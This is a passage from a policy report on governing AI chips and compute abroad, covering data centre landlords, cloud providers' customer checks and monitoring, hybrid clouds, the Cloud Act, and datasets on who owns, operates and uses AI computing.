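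Banks seem to be the strongest influence on landlords so far. After Bridge removed Megaspeed, US banks that had lent to its Malaysian facility tightened the wording of their loan documents to limit their legal risk, according to ChinaTechNews. DayOne has even more at stake. Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, reports that seven banks had just lent it another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion). DayOne also wants to sell shares in the United States, but its plans are on hold until it can show investors that it has no links left to Megaspeed. Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts would be less than 2% of DayOne's billings, which Hsiao puts above one gigawatt, so keeping this one tenant would not have been worth the risk.

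DayOne told its banks that it would formally end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, by late February 2027. Ending the lease protects the landlord, but it may make the chips harder to track. Malaysia has advised every other operator not to host Speedmatrix, which would need official permission to export the chips or sell them to most local buyers. Speedmatrix may therefore have no lawful place to put its servers. Before they leave, somebody should record their serial numbers and destination, ideally with a Malaysian official present. DayOne has not said publicly whether it will record this information.

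### Whether landlords should have legal duties

US law already gives landlords one duty. General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations forbids anyone to store, use, service or finance a controlled item if they know that a transaction involving it broke the rules. BIS also applies the prohibition abroad, so a Singaporean landlord that learned its tenant's chips had arrived through an unlawful sale could break US law by continuing to house them. BIS counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but such avoidance is difficult to prove against a landlord that followed the industry's custom of leaving tenants alone.

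If the law required landlords to count the chips in their buildings, they would no longer benefit from not checking. Landlords are also easier to find than their neocloud tenants, because an 18-megawatt data centre is much harder to move than an office is to close. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) describes how reporters who visited that company in November found locked doors and no staff in Singapore, and a two-desk office in Bangkok. There are also far fewer large landlords than tenants. McKinsey names five major ones outside mainland China, including DayOne and Bridge, and supervising those five would cover a good deal of the region's rented capacity.

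Landlords can fairly object that they don't know the end users. I think this is a decisive argument against making them responsible for remote access, because they would have to read their tenants' customer records and do a cloud provider's job with less information. The objection doesn't apply to a duty to count machines, which landlords can do without knowing who uses them.

Confidentiality is a more practical worry. Tenants don't want a landlord handling their servers, and a leaked register showing the location of thousands of valuable chips would interest thieves and foreign spies. A regulator could reduce the risk by having the landlord keep the serial numbers on site and report only totals and discrepancies.

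Landlords also fear lawsuits. If DayOne had evicted Speedmatrix in 2025 over a police investigation, and Speedmatrix had turned out to be innocent, DayOne might have owed it damages. The law could deal with this by stating when a landlord must act, such as after a listing or an unexplained gap in the count, and by protecting landlords that report in good faith. Many countries already give banks this protection when they report suspected money laundering.

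The remaining objection is that tenants will move to landlords who require less of them. That is less likely when space is scarce, and McKinsey cites figures from the property firm JLL showing vacancy in the region at about 7%, with 78% of the construction pipeline already committed up to 2027. But those figures predate the November rule. If Chinese demand falls, landlords with empty halls will be less selective about tenants, and a voluntary standard would probably fail just when it was needed. A rule that applied to every landlord in a country would hold up better.

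Malaysia could adopt such a rule to apply its own export permit, rather than to enforce American law, because the permit requires it to know when chips leave. The disclosure law it is considering already covers the number of chips a new data centre brings in, and could also cover the number that leave.

A landlord could help with remote access in one limited way. If BIS counts its threshold across a whole building, no single tenant can tell whether the building has exceeded it. Each tenant could tell the landlord the total processing performance it provides to Chinese companies, and the landlord could add up the figures and warn the tenants as the total approached the threshold of 12,000,000. The landlord would not need customers' names, but it would have to trust the tenants' figures unless an auditor had checked them.

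## Cloud and hybrid cloud, where users rent computing and never hold the chips

A cloud provider knows much more about who is using the chips than a landlord such as DayOne does, because it opens customers' accounts, allots the chips and sends the bills. The customer never holds the chips, so it loses all access to them when the provider ends the service. This makes a cutoff far more powerful than refusing to sell new chips to an owner that already has thousands.

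### How a provider controls access

If a robotics company in Jakarta wants to rent 64 H100s from a cloud provider in Johor, it will typically go through these steps:

1. **Account.** The company accepts the terms of service and supplies a way to pay. Every later permission is attached to this account.
2. **Identity check.** For a small customer, this may be no more than a working credit card and email address. For 64 H100s, a careful provider asks for company registration papers and the names of the owners.
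3. **Quota.** The provider limits how many chips the account may use at once. Large clouds often set the limit for their best chips at or near zero for new accounts, so the company has to ask for an increase.
4. **Scheduler.** This program decides which machines run whose work. It finds eight free servers with eight chips each, links them and starts the company's jobs.
5. **Logs.** The provider's systems record who signed in, from which internet address, what they started and how long it ran.
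6. **Suspension.** The provider can cut the quota, block sign-ins or stop the machines within minutes. It usually keeps the customer's stored files for a while in case of an appeal.

The identity check is the weakest step. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that customers can fake much of the information they give about themselves but can hardly alter the billing records of which chips they used and for how long. For the few customers large enough to train leading AI models, the paper suggests borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include paying investigators to find out who really owns a company.

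### What the provider can see in each kind of service

| | Managed model service | Virtual machines | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer rents | Answers from a model that the provider runs | Separate computers created by software on the provider's servers | Whole servers, with the customer's own software |
| Prompts, code and data | The provider's software processes them and can read them | The provider may be able to look, but its contract normally forbids it | The provider normally has no way in while the customer is using the server |
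| How busy each chip is | Visible | Usually visible | Visible only if the customer runs a monitoring program |
| Hours, power and network traffic | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The least it can stop | One request | One virtual machine | One server |

In a managed model service, the provider could notice a customer asking for help with a cyberattack and refuse only that request. How closely the provider monitors requests depends partly on the customer's contract. Microsoft, for example, has let approved customers of its hosted OpenAI models opt out of human review of suspicious prompts.

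With virtual machines, the provider runs a hypervisor, a program beneath the customer's operating system that divides up the server. The provider can use it to help measure how hard the processors are working without reading the customer's files. Bare-metal servers don't have the provider's hypervisor, but as Heim and colleagues explain, the provider still controls the network, so it can measure the traffic and cut the connection.

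These measurements reveal more about a customer's work than a landlord's electricity meter does. A large training run sends regular bursts of data between servers but little to the outside internet, while a chatbot exchanges data with the internet all day. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program trained on such measurements identified with 95% accuracy which of ten AI model designs a job was using.

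The result is encouraging, but in this kind of work researchers have mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, with nobody trying to fool them. If a provider checked 2,000 large jobs a year with a 5% error rate, it would misjudge about 100 of them. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what their jobs are for, then investigating when the measurements don't match. This could help a provider check a Chinese customer that claims the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, though it is harder to tell two kinds of training apart than to tell training from running a chatbot.

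The provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has used:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The November rule allows Chinese customers to use up to 757 H100s without a licence. A customer that used all 757 for 90 days at 34% utilisation, meaning 34% of peak speed, would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At this rate the customer would take more than 12 years to reach that threshold, so the November rule applies to far smaller users than the 2023 order did.

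Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, at the same utilisation, would take around 60,000 H100s. Using the chip's published 16-bit speed gives about 38,000. Either way, a provider would know if it had a customer of that size, but it could not tell from billing records alone whether the customer ran one enormous job or fifty smaller ones.

### How confidential computing narrows the view

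Encryption ordinarily protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt data before working on it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The H100 supports this, as do recent server processors from Intel and AMD. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor.
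2. When the customer's virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software on it and signs a report with that key.
3. The customer checks the signature, and checks that the software is what it expected.
4. The customer then sends the key that unlocks its data or AI model.
5. The hardware works on the decrypted data, while an administrator who looks at the protected memory from outside finds only encrypted data.

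The provider can no longer see the customer's code and data, but it still knows the account, the number of chips, the hours of use and the volume of traffic, and it can stop the machine. It therefore has most of the information about a remote user that matters under export law, namely who the user is and how much computing it gets.

The same technology could also let a customer prove to its provider or a regulator that, for example, it had run a particular safety test on a model, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues consider this promising but unproven in commercial use.

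However, the protection is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. They could use those keys to undermine Nvidia's version too. A cloud provider has this physical access, and a host country can get it by sending in police.

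### The case for making providers police their customers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud providers much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would have four roles:

- As securers, they would protect AI models and data from theft.
- As record-keepers, they would store information about who used how much computing, so that investigators could trace a model after an incident.
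- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their use matched what they had declared.
- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers that broke the rules.

Regulating AI through cloud providers is more precise than using export controls. A government can permit or refuse a shipment of chips but has little say afterwards, whereas a provider can adjust a customer's access every day. Regulators also have fewer firms to deal with, because one provider serves many AI companies. Much of this needs no new technology, since providers already keep records and suspend accounts. However, they cannot block a particular AI model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data.

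Richardson and colleagues extended the idea to cloud providers' foreign sites in 2025. The United States could ask American providers to keep records and enforce rules there, and China could do the same with Alibaba or Huawei.

Privacy is one objection. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover only the largest users, which are companies, and that privacy laws such as the European Union's protect individuals more than companies. But companies also have secrets, and foreign customers may not want an American provider to report on them to the US government. The EU's highest court has struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some information with the US. This would not reassure customers in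 countries without such an agreement.

Customers could also try to avoid reporting requirements by splitting their work between providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this is difficult if the reporting threshold sits just above the largest existing models. The next model typically needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would need more than ten big providers and would have to make their machines work together.

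This answer works well for giant training runs but poorly for the November rule, whose threshold is low and applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, 3,500 in total, without any provider exceeding the limit. It would struggle to train one model across all five, but it could easily run copies of a finished chatbot at each. The providers could detect this by comparing customer lists, but doing so might break competition law. BIS could avoid that problem by collecting the providers' figures and adding them up.

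The objection about incentives is harder to answer because providers earn money from the customers they would have to report. A neocloud that reports its largest customer may lose most of its revenue, whereas a bank that reports a money launderer loses one account among millions. Heim and colleagues worry most about developers that own their data centres or have close financial ties to their provider, as OpenAI has had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, because both sides gain if the developer moves quickly. They suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protections. Without such measures, verification by such a provider would be little better than self-reporting.

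Strict rules in one country may also drive customers to another. The paper discusses a "club" of countries that would get advanced chips only if they supervised their cloud providers. The November rule takes a rough version of this approach by threatening to penalise host countries that tolerate evasion, but it gives them no agreed standard to meet.

### The US customer-identification rule

The United States came close to requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for these checks (Justia, 2024), and the department published its proposal on 29 January 2024.

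The US Commerce Department's proposed rule would have applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", the renting of raw computing, and to their foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. They would have had to run customer identification programmes, find out who owned their foreign customers, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Access Partnership, a consultancy, notes that a provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have been exempt from the identification requirements.

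Much of the industry disliked it. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) objected that the scope was too broad and the definitions unclear. The coalition represents cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, most of them small or medium-sized, for which the paperwork would have been a greater burden than for Amazon. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, questioned whether identity checks would stop skilled attackers at all. It gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that got into American networks with valid accounts. This argument is strong for hacking but weaker for AI training, because a customer that needs thousands of chips for months cannot easily go unnoticed on somebody else's account.

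The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no events after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the legal database AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the AI reporting requirement, but not the 2021 order from his first term.

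American providers therefore have no general duty to identify foreign customers, although sanctions still bar them from serving certain people and companies. The November rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so a Chinese developer could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia and neither rule would require the provider to ask who owns the developer.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

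In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help investigate.

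On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Brad Smith told Microsoft's staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the article, including that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Smith said the investigators had used Microsoft's business records and not opened the ministry's files.

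An identity check could not have uncovered this, because Microsoft already knew who its customer was. Its billing records showed how much storage the ministry was buying, but not that the storage held phone calls. In May, Microsoft had said that earlier reviews found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith credited the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

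Microsoft could end the unit's access to those services but could not recover the data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also could not see how its software was used on the military's own servers. It continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

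The case supports half of what Heim and colleagues propose. Once Microsoft decided to act, it could withdraw particular services from one unit of one ministry, which no chip supplier or landlord could have done. But it learned of the prohibited use from journalists. Metadata can show that a customer has exceeded a computing limit, but enforcing a rule about what the computing is for will probably still depend on people willing to disclose how it is used.

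### Hybrid systems and who can turn them off

Microsoft's lack of visibility into customers' own servers matters for hybrid clouds, which place part or all of a provider's system in somebody else's building. Governments buy them because they want a large provider's software without sending their data to the provider's data centres. The parties can divide control in very different ways, as three products show.

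Amazon announced its AI Factories in December 2025. The customer supplies the building and power, and Amazon installs the chips, network and cloud services and runs them for that customer alone. Humain plans a related "AI Zone" with Amazon in Saudi Arabia, with up to 150,000 chips in a data centre that Humain builds. That is more than four times the 35,000 chips the United States authorised Humain to buy for itself in 2025. If Amazon holds the administrator rights, US officials can question an American company about the users.

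Oracle Alloy gives the local company a larger role. Oracle provides the cloud equipment and software, and a partner runs the service from its own data centre and sells it under its own name. Fujitsu does this in Japan. The partner knows who the end users are, but Oracle may know little more than how much capacity the partner uses.

Google Distributed Cloud comes in a connected version and an "air-gapped" one, which never needs a link to Google or the internet. Google, a local partner or the customer can operate the air-gapped version, and NATO has ordered it for sensitive work. The operator brings in updates as files and checks them before installation. Because the system has no outside link, Google cannot monitor it or switch it off remotely.

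| | Amazon AI Factory | Oracle Alloy | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | The customer can control its keys, normally through Amazon's key service | The partner or its customers can hold them | On site, under the customer's control |
| Administrator rights | Amazon | Mainly the partner, with support from Oracle | Whichever operator the customer chooses |
| Updates | Amazon makes and installs them | Oracle makes them; the partner has more say over operations | Google makes them; the operator installs them |
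| If the provider withdraws | Amazon has published no period for which it would keep running | It depends on the contract and the partner's skills | It can keep running, but without new fixes |

A broken connection differs from a deliberate withdrawal. The ordinary form of Microsoft's Azure Local, another hybrid product, must contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it misses that deadline, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer cannot create new ones. An air-gapped system has no such deadline, which makes it the safest choice for a host that fears a sudden cutoff.

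If the provider withdraws permanently, the system gradually becomes outdated and harder to repair, much as chips do without Nvidia's updates and spare parts. Missing security fixes matter less for an air-gapped system than for most because outsiders have trouble reaching it. The system could plausibly work for years, but a buyer should test this by running it for a few months without the provider's help, and should keep spare parts on site.

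The supplier's government worries about the same independence that reassures the host. If a foreign ministry ran an air-gapped cluster of American chips, BIS could learn who used it only from the ministry's reports or an inspection. The cluster would have no internet connection, so it would at least be difficult for a company in Shanghai to use it remotely. But someone could carry a model in on a disk and train it there.

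### The Cloud Act and what local ownership changes

American providers are also subject to American courts. In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply in Ireland. Congress settled the matter with the 2018 Cloud Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data), which covers any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control".

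Under the act, officials still need the usual legal process to get data from foreign data centres. This generally means a judge's warrant for the contents of messages or files, and the provider can challenge the order. But a US court can still order the release of data that a provider has promised to keep in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened.

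Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 to address such concerns. It has separate German companies, staff who live in the EU, and its own billing and identity systems. Amazon says that the cloud could run indefinitely if cut off from the rest of the world, and that in an emergency its European staff would have a copy of the source code they need to maintain it. These measures seriously address the fear of a shutdown, but they are a weaker answer to the Cloud Act because Amazon still owns the business. A US court might decide that the parent company controls the data, even if German law and the company's internal rules hinder its access.

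Local ownership further limits foreign control. The French company S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in France with its own staff. In December 2025 it met SecNumCloud, a French government security standard that caps non-European shareholdings at 24% individually and 39% collectively. Google should not have S3NS customers' files or passwords, so it should be unable to hand over the files if a US court ordered it to. But Thales does business in the United States, so an American court could try to claim authority over Thales itself.

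Customers can protect themselves with any provider by keeping the encryption keys elsewhere, so the provider can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because the chips have to decrypt data to use it, and the customer then has to rely on confidential computing as well.

The Cloud Act concerns only the disclosure of data. Orders to stop a service come from other laws, mainly sanctions and export controls, and these laws need not be American. In July 2025, after the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A locally owned Indian provider would have had less reason to comply with the EU sanctions.

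A data centre is subject to the laws of both its operator's home country and the country where its servers sit. The consultant Hugo Carreira overlooks the host country's law when he says, in Fast Company Middle East's sponsored article *The GCC’s AI sovereignty debate is moving from data residency*, that "jurisdiction follows the operator, not the server". Replacing an American operator with a Chinese one would only change which foreign law applies, because China can also compel its companies to produce data they hold abroad, as Richardson and colleagues note.

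Local ownership gives the Gulf states less privacy from Washington than it might seem to. Investigators at least need a warrant to read the files of an Amazon customer in Riyadh, whereas a G42 customer's protection depends on what G42 has agreed to show US officials through its common operating picture.

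## How much computing outside the United States foreign companies run

How far American law reaches into computing abroad depends partly on how much of it American companies run. Richardson and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure this. US companies operated 18% of the data centre projects they could identify outside the United States by number, and 48% by value. Both figures come from public announcements, and the 48% depends heavily on how the researchers filled gaps in the data.

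### How the researchers counted 775 projects

In 2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies to build them. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They checked all the information themselves and recorded 26 variables for each project. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

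The question's wording probably affected the sample, because the phrase "sovereign compute project" describes a government-backed supercomputer or a partnership with Microsoft better than it describes a neocloud renting a data hall in Johor.

The researchers identified operators by starting with 26 well-known companies, assuming that each was the operator wherever it appeared, and then checking every case. They removed companies that had supplied only money or hardware. The list includes Equinix, which is a landlord, so an American company does not always hold the administrator rights in a project that counts as US-operated.

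Few projects had published how many chips they would use, so the researchers used announced investment as a substitute for computing power. This is better than counting projects, which would give a ministry's server room the same weight as a large cloud region. But a dollar spent on a building counts the same as a dollar spent on chips, which distorts the figures for colocation. At the construction costs that Pilz and Heim gave in 2023, a landlord's $1 billion buys 100 to 200 megawatts of data centre without the chips. At the reported cost of Stargate UAE, $1 billion buys about 33 megawatts with the chips included. If the tenants' spending goes unannounced, the measure could understate the computing in a colocated site by a factor of three to six.

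### What they found

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese company, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic company in any other country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

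(The third row is part of the second, and rounding keeps some columns from adding up to exactly 100%. "AI" means that public sources described the project as having AI uses.)

Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, adding the American share of 48% to the Chinese share of 5%. But most of the Chinese share is in China, where those companies are domestic, so the table supports a figure nearer 49%.

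The row for other foreign companies also looks odd, because they ran about 93 projects but their share of value rounds to zero. That would mean the projects were worth less than $2 billion in total. Most probably had no published investment figure and so added nothing to the total.

American companies are involved in many more projects than they operate. They had some role, such as owner, funder or hardware supplier, in projects accounting for 93% of the AI value. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs. US export law can therefore affect many projects that have no American operator for the US government to give orders to.

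American and Chinese operators rarely competed within the same country. In 26 countries, US companies accounted for all the value that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator, and in eight countries Chinese companies did. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both.

### How far the missing operators could move the result

The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the projects by value. American companies' share stays at 48% if they run none of these projects and rises to 84% if they run all of them. Excluding these projects gives a share of 75%, which the researchers take as a sign that their main estimate may be too low.

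That 75% is probably too high. Of the 26 companies on the starting list, 22 were American or Chinese, so the search was more likely to identify Amazon than a local telecoms company in Vietnam. Large American clouds also tend to publicise their investments. Local companies therefore probably make up a larger share of the unidentified operators than of the identified ones.

Some operators were missing because the dataset includes planned data centres as well as working ones, and a developer may announce a site years before choosing who will run it. The 48% is therefore partly a share of what companies said they would spend. About 12% of all the projects had reported a serious setback, such as a delay or cancellation, and the rate was higher in Malaysia (30%) and Russia (36%).

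Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the United States made its chip deals with the Gulf states. Adding just one project, Stargate UAE, at $30 billion and with American operators, would raise the US share of value from 48% to 52%, while a project of the same size with a local operator would lower it to 44%. Richardson and colleagues presented the study with the same data at a conference in 2026, so nobody has yet repeated the count for the period in which most of the Gulf's AI data centres began.

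### Location, provider and chip maker

A second group of researchers avoided announcements and looked at what cloud companies actually offer their customers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), divide a country's control over AI computing into three levels:

1. how much AI computing is on its territory;
2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
3. the nationality of the companies that make the chips.

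ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a study of nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the global public cloud market. The study counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries offered AI chips. In nine of those countries the chips were suitable only for running finished models, not for training new ones.

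The European Union hosted 27 of the 132 AI regions, one more than the United States and five more than China. But European companies operated only six AI regions anywhere, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald, while American companies operated 87 and Chinese companies 39. South Africa had four AI regions, as many as South Korea, and iAfrica reports that foreign companies owned all of them.

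The third level, chip supply, is the most concentrated. American companies design more than 95% of the chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, and only the United States and China have any chips from domestic suppliers. Even Chinese providers used Nvidia chips in 16 of their 19 AI regions outside China. At those sites, China could give orders to the operator, while US export law covered the hardware.

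The Oxford figures also provide a rough check on the 775 projects. American companies ran 63 of the 106 AI regions outside the United States, or 59%, close to the 56% of AI value that Richardson and colleagues found. The two numbers agree partly by luck, because the Oxford census covers only nine chosen providers. G42 and Humain could not appear in it, and no country in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could have a domestic provider. ITPro quotes the Oxford researchers' warning that smaller local clouds may contribute meaningfully in their home markets.

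Region counts also do not measure size. Providers do not publish how many chips they have, so a region with a hundred H100s counts as much as one with 50,000.

The OECD maintains a newer version that collects data automatically from the providers' systems. It counts availability zones, which are smaller than regions, and grades each by the best chip on offer. The top grade covers both Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and its B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip with about 12 times the A100's total processing performance (TPP). The new version covers seven providers and does not yet include Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. Exoscale is the only European company still covered, so the new figures are a poor guide to how Europe's share has changed since the original study.

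### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset that estimates how many leading AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered and who owns them. The ownership estimates are based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The dataset measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

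A Blackwell Ultra chip is about 2.5 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method but 3.8 by total processing performance (TPP), so anyone comparing Epoch AI's totals with an export quota has to convert the totals first.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It is still revising its figures, and in April 2026 it found that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

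When one company rents chips from another, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. This is a sensible rule for measuring ownership, but it credits almost no chips to some of the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) counts many of the same chips by who uses them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Together they used roughly 15% of the world total but owned very little of it.

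The ownership data counts an Amazon chip as Amazon's whether it is in Ohio or Riyadh, so it does not show where chips are. Epoch AI released a third dataset, on location, in October 2026, based on customs records. Epoch estimates that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18% in all other countries.

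That last figure puts the study of 775 projects in proportion. Richardson and colleagues estimated that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing, or 80% for AI. They took the 54% of capacity that is on American soil and added the American operators' share of the rest. But the 54% comes from a count of the largest cloud companies' data centres, many of which do little AI work. With Epoch AI's customs figures for AI chips, the sum becomes

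72% + (18% × 56%) ≈ 82%.

If every unidentified operator of an AI project were American, the share within American reach would be about 87%. Either way, most of that share comes from computing located in the United States, and US companies' operations abroad add only 10 to 15 percentage points.

### One project under five counting rules

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could count as Emirati or American:

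| What is counted | Country that gets the credit | How existing datasets would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United Arab Emirates | Epoch AI's customs data would place the chips there |
| Owner | Probably the UAE, or the United States if Oracle owns the chips | Epoch AI's ownership data would credit "Other" companies or Oracle |
| Operator | United States | Richardson and colleagues' method would credit OpenAI and Oracle |
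| End user | United States | Epoch AI's user data would credit OpenAI |
| Chip maker | United States | The Oxford study would miss it, because Oracle is not one of its nine providers |

The UAE hosts a huge amount of AI computing, and American companies run and use all of it. Those chips count toward both the UAE's total by location and the American total by operator, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

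In Malaysia, counting computing by end user makes the greatest difference. About half of the country's working capacity is thought to serve the Chinese market, though a count by location would assign all of it to Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes such remote use in its estimate of China's computing power, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's ownership data would credit the same rented chips to the cloud company in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's method is more useful for judging the November export rule, but its wide range shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows about remote use.

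### What nobody has counted

No public dataset records how many chips each tenant keeps in each colocation building. Epoch AI estimates how many chips large companies own worldwide, and a landlord may publish its total megawatts, but no public source connects the two. An outsider could not have learned from these sources how many chips Speedmatrix had at DayOne.

The data also leave out operating agreements. Richardson and colleagues would code a joint venture run by an American company as US-operated whether the local partner could replace that company in 90 days or only after ten years. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) does not separate owners from operators, and counts Nvidia chips by "owner/operator".

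Data on end users is the scarcest. Epoch AI's user estimates cover five American AI developers, and its estimates of chip smuggling leave out chips that Chinese customers use through foreign clouds. Nobody has published a count of remote users by the country where their ultimate parent company is headquartered.

Some of this information exists but isn't public. Nvidia reportedly collects customer lists from neoclouds, and BIS receives details of owners and users in licence applications. BIS could publish totals for each country without naming any company, such as the number of licensed chips owned by local firms and the number operated by American firms. Malaysia could do the same if it adopts its proposed disclosure law and extends it to tenants and their customers.
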